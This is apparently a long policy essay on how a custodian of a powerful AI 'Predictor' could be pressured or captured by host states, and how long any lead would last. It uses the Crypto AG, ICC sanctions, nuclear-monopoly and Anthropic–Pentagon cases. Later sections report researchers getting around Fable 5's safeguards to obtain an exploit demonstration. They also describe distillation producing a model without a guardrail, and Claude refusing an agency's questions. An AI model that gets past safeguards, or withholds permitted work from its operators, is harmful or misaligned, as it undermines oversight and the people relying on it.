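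Crypto AG sold many countries machines with encryption weak enough for its owners, the CIA and Germany's BND, to break. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. At times, including in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald. The two agencies shared the company's profits, so its customers paid for the operation. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND left in 1993 and the CIA stayed until the company's liquidation in 2018.

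*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the owners and the weak machines since autumn 1993. With American consent, the service later used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself. The committee considered this legal under Swiss law but thought it wrong that the service had not told its ministers. The service told the defence minister only in 2019. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), only the service's successive heads and at most two of its other employees had known.

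The committee pointed out that Swiss companies benefit abroad from their country's neutral image. That gives foreign intelligence agencies a reason to hide behind them. A country can stay out of wars and still let its intelligence service cooperate with one side. Hosting the Predictor in a neutral country could make it more dangerous if it were captured, because governments would send it more revealing questions and check its answers less carefully.

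Governments that could inspect their machines were safer. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the designs. Another Swiss company, Omnisec, did sell them insecure equipment, but the defence ministry found and fixed the problem. Most users of a Predictor could not inspect its weights, so inspectors from several countries would need to do it for them. The custodian should also publish who controls it. In 1994 and 1995, Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned Crypto AG and had to give up.

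In December 2019 the Swiss government responded to the scandal by suspending the general export licences of the companies that had taken over Crypto AG's business. GPDel found no legal justification for this and concluded that the economics ministry apparently wanted to avoid bad publicity. An embarrassed host government could likewise hold up the permits of a custodian that had done nothing wrong.

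### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, has far more legal and diplomatic protection than LawZero because it has a headquarters agreement, 125 member states and a friendly host. But in February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions against people involved in its investigations of Americans and their allies. He objected to an investigation in Afghanistan and to arrest warrants for Israeli leaders because neither the United States nor Israel is a member. By August 2026 his administration had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, according to the Associated Press article *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026).

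These sanctions affected officials outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost credit cards from banks in the Netherlands and Canada, and a French colleague can no longer use Visa or Mastercard, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported losing his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft disputes this.

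On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that a temporary licence allows salaries, rent and other routine payments until 7 April 2027. The United States might extend or shorten that period depending on whether the member states address American concerns. A separate licence lets American companies supply certain communications services and business software.

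The sanctions can influence even companies with no legal duty to obey them. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks may stop serving the Court because they fear losing access to the American banking system. The headquarters agreement limits what the Dutch government can do to the Court, but the agreement cannot make a Dutch bank that fears sanctions process the Court's payroll. The EU could apply its blocking statute, but IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) casts doubt on whether the threat of a European fine would change a bank's decision. SWIFT's decision in 2018 supports that doubt.

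The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, calls the blocking statute the "nuclear option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026) reports that in early December the EU said it was ready to take all necessary measures but announced none.

The Netherlands is negotiating with Washington. The Rights Forum, a Dutch campaign group, cites diplomatic sources who say the talks would weaken the Court's powers (Darroch's *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (2026)). One proposal would give heads of state and government immunity from prosecution. Berendsen did not comment on the claims, but he said that no solution should undermine the Court's founding treaty (ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales”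 para proteger a la CPI* (2026)). If the Rights Forum is right, the host is considering changing the Court's mission to keep it open. The host of a Predictor might similarly offer a foreign government priority access in return for lifting sanctions.

Sanctions also affect a custodian through its employees. The ban on dealing with the Court applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. If the United States imposed the same ban on a custodian in Montreal, its American researchers would have to leave or obtain a licence. The custodian could keep running without them if it recruited widely and never let people of one nationality fill all the essential jobs.

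The Court prepared by replacing Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, paying some salaries months in advance and making new banking arrangements. A custodian could take the same steps cheaply before anyone threatened it.

### LawZero in Montreal and Berlin

LawZero is a Canadian nonprofit incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada. It has not said exactly where in Canada it will put the computers it is setting up with Hypertec and 5C, or whether its planned Berlin office will hold a copy of the weights.

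| Part of LawZero | Location or source | Government with most influence over it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Montreal | Canada |
| Main computers | Canada | Canada |
| Second office | Berlin | Germany |
| Advanced chips | Probably NVIDIA | United States |
| Private funding | Mostly American organizations | United States |
| Staff | LawZero gives no breakdown by nationality | Each person's home country |

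Canadian police can search LawZero's offices with a judge's warrant. The cabinet decides which technologies need an export permit. It added quantum computers and advanced semiconductors to that list in 2024, and it could add model weights without a new act of Parliament. In an international emergency, the Emergencies Act lets the cabinet take control of property and particular industries, subject to Parliament's review.

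Canada has used the Emergencies Act once, against protesters who blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings in February 2022. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. Almost two years later, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, too late to help anyone who had needed the money. If a custodian had to hand over the AI's model weights for two weeks, the damage would be permanent, whereas losing its accounts for that long might make it miss a payroll.

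German police can search the Berlin office, normally with a judge's warrant. The economy ministry can also intervene in individual transactions to protect national security. In April 2022 it used this power to put the German subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, under a state trustee. If Berlin employees only sent questions to a model in Canada, the German government could stop their work or demand their records, but there would be no weights in Berlin to seize.

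The United States has influence over LawZero without hosting it. The Canadian bank RBC puts NVIDIA's share of the advanced AI chip market at 80 to 90 percent. Canadian companies depend on NVIDIA's chips. Hypertec, for example, plans to use nearly 100,000 of them in Europe. An American ban on new chips would affect LawZero slowly, because the chips it already has would keep working. LawZero could still run its Predictor for several years but would struggle to train a larger one.

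Sanctions would work faster. They would stop donations from every private funder LawZero names, since all are American organizations except Jaan Tallinn, who gives through one. A president would need to issue a new order, because the existing one concerns the Court. LawZero has done nothing comparable to prosecuting a US ally, so sanctions are unlikely while its model is weak. Money from Canada and Germany would help it survive sanctions if it could find a bank willing to receive the payments.

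The Canadian government is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Its funding programme for a public AI supercomputer requires Canadian institutions to own the main machines or control them by contract. Applicants must also limit cases where "a foreign party can unilaterally restrict use or access", according to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). LawZero could adopt the same conditions for its own computers, but they would not solve the shortage of alternatives to NVIDIA.

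Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico forbids each country from requiring companies to use computers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. RBC notes that this rule has no general exception for public policy, although the agreement has exceptions for national security and government purchasing. Canada could probably still require LawZero to keep the weights in Canada as a condition of its grant, because a grant condition is not a condition of doing business. A law requiring every company to keep its Predictor in Canada would be easier to challenge.

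The American government listed Canada's sovereign computing plans as a trade barrier in March 2026. Canada has yielded to American pressure over technology policy before. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Control of a Predictor matters more than a tax, but under similar pressure Canada would have to weigh LawZero's independence against exports that support a large part of its economy.

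### Comparing the possible hosts

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Middle power, such as Canada | It would find it harder to use the Predictor to dominate others | A great power can put pressure on it through trade, banks and chips |
| Traditionally neutral state, such as Switzerland | Rival countries may both accept it | Its reputation can hide foreign control |
| Great power, such as the United States | It can resist foreign pressure and pay for strong security | Almost nobody can stop it from taking over the Predictor |
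| Several countries at once | No single host can shut everything down | More governments can seize a copy |

A middle power seems a better host if it has partners. Canada alone would find it hard to resist the United States, but Canada and Germany together could call on the EU, whose market matters to American companies. EU support may help less than one might hope, though, since eight weeks after the sanctions on the Court, the EU had not agreed on any concrete protection.

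Hosting the AI in several countries can be safer or riskier, depending on what each one holds. Suppose each of two hosts has an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of turning against the custodian. If both have a complete copy of the model, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one government seizes it, but only a 0.25 percent chance that both shut it down. If one country has the encrypted weights and the other has the key, the chance of seizure falls to 0.25 percent and the chance of a shutdown rises to about 10 percent.

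The custodian should split the weights and the key if it can, because a temporary shutdown usually does less harm than the seizure of a dangerous model. But this mainly protects stored copies, not the running model. The calculation is also too optimistic about Canada and Germany, because they are allies and the same reason might lead both to turn against the custodian.

### Does the host need to be strong?

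In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that private AI laboratories could not protect their most important secrets from Chinese spies and that the US government would have to step in. By this reasoning, a small country is a dangerous place to keep a powerful Predictor. A stronger government could steal the weights, bribe the staff or threaten the host until it gave in, and the country most willing to use force would end up controlling the Predictor.

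But a government strong enough to keep everyone else out can take the Predictor for itself. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models without giving details of the threat, and its closest allies could only ask for it to be restored. Bengio's objection to any one government holding superintelligence applies most strongly to a country that already leads in chips, military power and finance.

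The two sides partly mean different things by strength. A middle power can pay for guards, vetted staff and good computer security, especially if its allies share what they know about foreign spies. It cannot easily protect a custodian from a country that controls its main export market and supplies its chips. Canada also relies on the United States for much of its defence, and in 2025 Trump repeatedly said Canada should become the 51st American state. An American guarantee to protect LawZero would therefore come from the government best able to demand the AI's weights.

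## How long could one custodian keep it to itself?

A custodian could lose its lead even if no host or thief ever got its weights, because rivals would be trying to build their own Predictor. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months. It was also the only country to have put its own stealth aircraft into service for more than 30 years. In 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were only about four months behind the best models that companies kept private.

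### Atomic and hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion, like that of an ordinary atomic bomb, to set off fusion in a second stage, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The table shows the number of months from the first American test of each weapon to each later country's first successful full-scale test. Most of the fission dates are in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

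| Country | First fission test | Months after the US | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Months after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 | November 1952 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 49 | November 1955 | 37 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 87 | November 1957 | 60 |
| France | February 1960 | 175 | August 1968 | 190 |
| China | October 1964 | 231 | June 1967 | 176 |
| India | May 1974 | 346 | Claimed in 1998, but disputed | – |
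| Pakistan | May 1998 | 634 | None | – |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 735 | Claimed in 2017 | – |

The Soviet interval is the best guide to how long a lead lasts against a rival that is trying as hard as it can. The long intervals near the bottom are a poor measure of how long a bomb takes to copy, because not every country tried right away. Pakistan began its programme only in the 1970s, and rich countries such as Canada and Japan never built a bomb.

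### What the Soviet Union owed to spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. In June 1945, before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet leaders had their scientists copy that design for the 1949 test, although the scientists were already working on a lighter, more powerful one. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and served nine years in a British prison.

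The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. On that estimate, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted roughly 61 to 73 months without espionage.

Some of the information that helped rivals build a bomb was public. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, which no spy could have done in 1944. A few days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that explained in general terms how the Americans had made their uranium and plutonium. A rival could learn from it which methods were worth trying, though it left out the bomb's design.

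The Soviet Union spent most of the 49 months finding uranium, building reactors and extracting plutonium. It had to do this work even with the information from Fuchs and the Smyth Report, and it used hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners. Its first large production reactor started only in June 1948.

Espionage seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but they did not work, and the Americans found the two-stage design in 1951, after his arrest. As far as historians know, Soviet scientists worked out that design largely for themselves, and they still tested it 37 months after the Americans did. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, compared with about 87 for the United States. Later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, so they did not have to spend years deciding whether to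 fund one.

### Khan's centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch firm that worked on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The firm's client was part of Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to make reactor fuel. Khan went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium within about ten years.

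Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. One employee's access had thus spread a secret held by three governments to four more countries, including Pakistan. But the buyers progressed slowly. Iran obtained its first drawings in 1987 and announced only in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level a power station needs. Libya bought designs, thousands of parts and plans for a warhead, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

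### Why stealth fighters took longer

Libya's failure fits the argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) that catching up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons is much harder than it was a century ago, although many scholars assume it is still possible. The paper attributes the change to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the skill needed to make them work together is tacit, which means people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across thousands of engineers, so no single defector could take it all with them.

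They compare Germany's effort to match a new kind of British battleship with China's effort to copy an American stealth fighter, the F-22. Britain launched the battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite having little experience of building such ships. China had far more help in copying the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, but it had weaker engines than the F-22 and features that made it easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on developing engines between 2010 and 2015, and one still exploded in a ground test.

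Even the country that invented something can lose the ability to make it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to produce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left.

China has since put better domestic engines in the J-20 and built it in large numbers, so the American lead was long but not permanent. The J-20 is also a poor guide to the theft of a Predictor, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, while China's hackers got drawings and still had to build the aircraft. Tacit skill would protect the custodian's lead in training the next model, and that lead would matter if the next model were much better.

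### Money and organization

A country can understand a weapon and still be unable to adopt it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a country needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers, for example, are expensive, and a navy needs years to train pilots and deck crews to work together.

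A small Predictor would be cheap to run, so most governments that had the weights could afford to use it. Reorganizing to make use of it might be harder. A ministry would have to turn its problems into precise statements, learn when to rely on a probability and persuade officials to act on it. Six people planning an attack would have very little to reorganize, so this would slow them less than it would slow a large army.

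Horowitz's article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) left open how long the first country to develop military uses of AI would keep its advantage. If companies drive AI's development, those uses could spread quickly and leave the first country with little advantage. But if military uses are hard to adapt from commercial AI, the leaders could keep their advantage for longer.

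### The lag in AI

The best available measure of how fast AI spreads is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score, rather than one too close to call. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

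Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's average of four months, the true gap would be nearly eight months.

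Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from November 2025. AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other abilities or predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

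That caution was justified. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested a newer open model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag also varies with the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test that uses photos of furniture assembly. No one has a comparable test for a Predictor's most valuable answers, which are about unsolved scientific questions.

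A custodian's nearest rival would probably be another company with a closed model, and the gap between closed models can be much smaller than the gap between open and closed ones. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models that scored within 1.4 points of each other on Epoch's index, while the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points.

### How rivals catch up

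One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A customer allowed to ask a Predictor 100,000 questions a day would have 36.5 million answers after a year. A model trained on those answers would be weak on subjects where the guardrail had withheld them, but it would have no guardrail of its own unless the customer added one. The custodian could slow this down by limiting how many questions each customer may ask, though that would also restrict customers with honest reasons for asking a lot.

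Theft of the weights would end the lead at once, even for abilities the custodian had never let anybody use.

Rivals can also do their own research. LawZero has already published its theory, and a successful Predictor would prove that the method works, just as Hiroshima proved to other countries that an atomic bomb could be built. A rival that starts two years later would also need only an eighth of the computing, if training methods keep improving at their recent rate.

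### What chip export controls change

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025, for instance, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had previously allowed.

How much chip controls would delay a rival depends heavily on the size of the model. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips could do the 9 × 10²³ operations for a Predictor with 10 billion weights in 26 days. Controls could hardly stop a large country from getting 1,000 chips. A model with 100 times as many weights, trained on the same data, would need 100 times as many operations. A company with 26,000 chips could train it in 100 days. A rival with only 5,000 would need about 520 days, so the shortage would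 add 14 months to the custodian's lead.

Better methods can make up for some of this. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was trained with less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is rough. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0. Export controls may have lengthened the lag, but it is still far shorter than the 49 months of the atomic monopoly.

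Only the governments that control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines can impose effective export controls. A custodian in Montreal would depend on Washington to maintain them, and Washington might bargain them away.

### A defence that takes 12 months

Suppose the Predictor shows how to attack the control systems of water utilities, and also how to protect them. The defence takes 12 months to install everywhere, and a rival learns of the attack when the custodian's lead runs out. The period of danger is

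installation time − lead,

or zero if the lead is longer. With a lead of 49 months, the defenders finish 37 months early. With a lead of four months, some utilities are exposed for another eight.

The comparison shows how much the length of a lead matters, but the nuclear and AI figures measure different things. The 49 months run from one government's first test to another's. The four months run from a company's release of a model to the date when anyone can download one about as good, so they leave out any time the company used the model privately. Matching the released model also doesn't usually close the gap, because the company has usually released something better by then, whereas a country can destroy a city with its first atomic bomb.

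After its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons than the United States. In 1950 it had about five, while the United States had about 300. Similarly, an open model that matches a closed one on tests may be less reliable in a long project.

The United States was able to detect the end of its nuclear monopoly. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American plane collected radioactive debris from the explosion, according to Scientific American. But American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A custodian might never find out that a rival had a Predictor, so it should plan for a shorter lead than it expects.

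### Is a short lead worthless?

For some dangers, four months is too little to justify giving one body so much power. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for doses. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break, and four months would make little difference to a task that long.

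But a lead can be useful even if it is too short to finish the job. Say a country has 1,200 water utilities and can protect 100 a month, and the largest 400 serve 80 percent of its people. If it protects those 400 first, only 20 percent of the population is still exposed when the four-month lead ends. With no lead, everyone would have been exposed on the first day. AISI similarly describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

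Preparation before the Predictor exists can help even more. If the country lists its utilities, trains the engineers and signs the contracts in advance, it might cut a 12-month job to four months. Vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment also help, because they work against many threats and the country can start building them without a Predictor's answer. The custodian could also delay asking a dangerous question until the people who would need the defence are ready.

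A custodian that stays ahead gets a new four-month lead with each new ability. This gives regular warning of what is about to become widely available, but the leads do not add up to a long one, because the defenders have to start again each time.

The custodian is also most dangerous during these months, because nobody else can match its answers. Four months is long enough to steal money with a secret software flaw, or perhaps to carry out a coup. A short lead is therefore worth having only if the rules for using it already exist. If a custodian took three of its four months to decide whom to warn, the water utilities would have one month left. The United States had a far longer lead with the atomic bomb and still failed to reach an agreement on controlling it.

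## Would any arrangement hold under state pressure?

In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to influence how their government would use it. Many at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered in May. The physicist James Franck, a refugee from the Nazis, had taken the job on condition that he could tell senior policymakers his views on the bomb's use. He chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard, that finished its report on 11 June.

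The Franck Report predicted that if the United States used the atomic bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose other countries' trust and start an arms race. The report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but officials told him Stimson was away. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read it. Stimson's advisers had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb on Japan without warning. Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists then told the advisers that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

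In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists failed partly because officials wanted to end the war quickly and other experts disagreed with them. Secrecy rules also kept the scientists from appealing to Congress or the public. Most importantly, the army already had the bombs and did not need the scientists' consent. A Predictor's builders would have the same problem once it was trained, because a government with the weights and enough computers could run the model even if all the builders resigned.

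### Grants and contracts

A government that pays a custodian can stop paying or attach new conditions. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants to Columbia University, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Columbia agreed in July to pay about $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and most of its grants resumed. Harvard rejected similar demands in April and lost more than $2 billion in funding, but a federal judge ruled in September that the cuts were unlawful. Harvard could wait almost five months for that ruling because it had an endowment of about $53 billion, whereas LawZero has no comparable reserve.

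In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The two restrictions were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

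On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it, or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

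Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. The court permanently blocked the broader ban.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", whereas the law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary". The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as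 a result. The majority found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts but cannot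 enforce the broader ban.

A Predictor's guardrail is supposed to refuse some questions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A custodian that refused to answer a weapons question could lose all its defence work, and so could contractors that relied on its answers.

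The government's side also has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a vendor able to withhold critical technology creates a risk whatever its motives. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and would not choose a Predictor's custodian. But this argument justifies only buying from another vendor, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, and not barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

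Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A company with that many private customers and investors can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a nonprofit that depends on grants from two governments would find it much harder to refuse them.

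### Rules and permits

A government can also require a permit for something the custodian does every day, and then withhold the permit. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked this way. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement in a private letter three days after the models launched.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's own account, and the government had not explained its order in detail.

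The department lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant share of computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI, which had received no such order, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved, though Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

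In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland called the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company so far. They reported doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model, but the government lifted the order before any court ruled on the question. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months, yet the Commerce Department's letter made it shut down its best models the same day. A government needs some power to act this fast, since a guardrail may really have failed. But it could use the same power, with as little explanation, against a custodian that had only refused a request.

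### What the Defense Production Act could demand

Legal compulsion is an order to do something, backed by fines or prison. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make American companies put government orders ahead of other customers' when national defence requires it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

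Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has decided how far it reaches into AI. Its possible demands run from fairly safe legal ground to very weak:

- The government could put its own questions at the front of the queue or reserve computing time. It could also take NVIDIA's next chips ahead of a Canadian custodian.
- It could order a company to supply an existing model without the usual limits on use. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have called its two limits regular terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model Anthropic already sold.
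- It could order a company to train a new model without safeguards. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and the company could also object that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects.
- It could demand the weights themselves. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so this demand would probably need another law.

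A Predictor would be more vulnerable than Claude to the government's demand for an existing product, because part of its guardrail is separate software. The government could claim it was ordering the same Predictor with that software switched off.

Public resistance to a legal order sometimes works. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead killer's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order openly, and the FBI dropped the case in March after paying someone else to unlock the phone. In 2008 the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, got the FBI to withdraw a secret demand for information about a user. But Yahoo lost a secret court case over surveillance the same year and complied after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The public did not learn of that threat until 2014.

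### Seizure and nationalization

A government can seize a custodian's property openly. In April 1952 President Truman took control of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A court could also return a Predictor's computers, but it could not be sure the government hadn't kept a copy of the weights. A government could avoid the courts by stealing the weights, or by buying the custodian in secret, as the CIA and the BND did with Crypto AG.

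Some critics think a state would take over any decisive AI, whatever the custodian's charter said. Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies might join by formal agreement, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. The research group Convergence Analysis thought in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government was more likely to add controls one at a time and leave the companies in private hands.

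The gradual method is cheaper for the government than taking over a company outright, because the US Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last funding round before the June order, so buying it could have cost close to a trillion dollars. The Commerce Department obtained promises of early access and computing power with a letter that cost almost nothing. LawZero would be harder for an investor to capture because it has no shareholders to buy out, but for the same reason a government could probably take it over for less.

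The events of 2026 only partly support the gradual prediction. The government gained influence over who could use the newest models and when, but it did not gain ownership, and Anthropic still refused the two military uses that started the dispute. States also don't always keep their monopolies on technology. Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors eight years after forbidding it. Critics can fairly reply that no AI is yet powerful enough to test their claim, but that also means the claim is unproven.

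In 2024 Bengio called outright nationalization unlikely "in the current environment" and suggested partnerships in which companies would do the most advanced work under a secure government umbrella. He wanted governments to have substantial control over AI but warned that it could take years to create the institutions needed to stop a single government from abusing it.

He was no more confident about the politics in 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that today's democratic institutions are not robust enough for the changes AI will bring. He thought the biggest policy challenge was getting countries to agree despite competition and strong distrust. He said the founders of the United Nations had hoped countries would share power, but that the world had lost this principle and perhaps never made it work.

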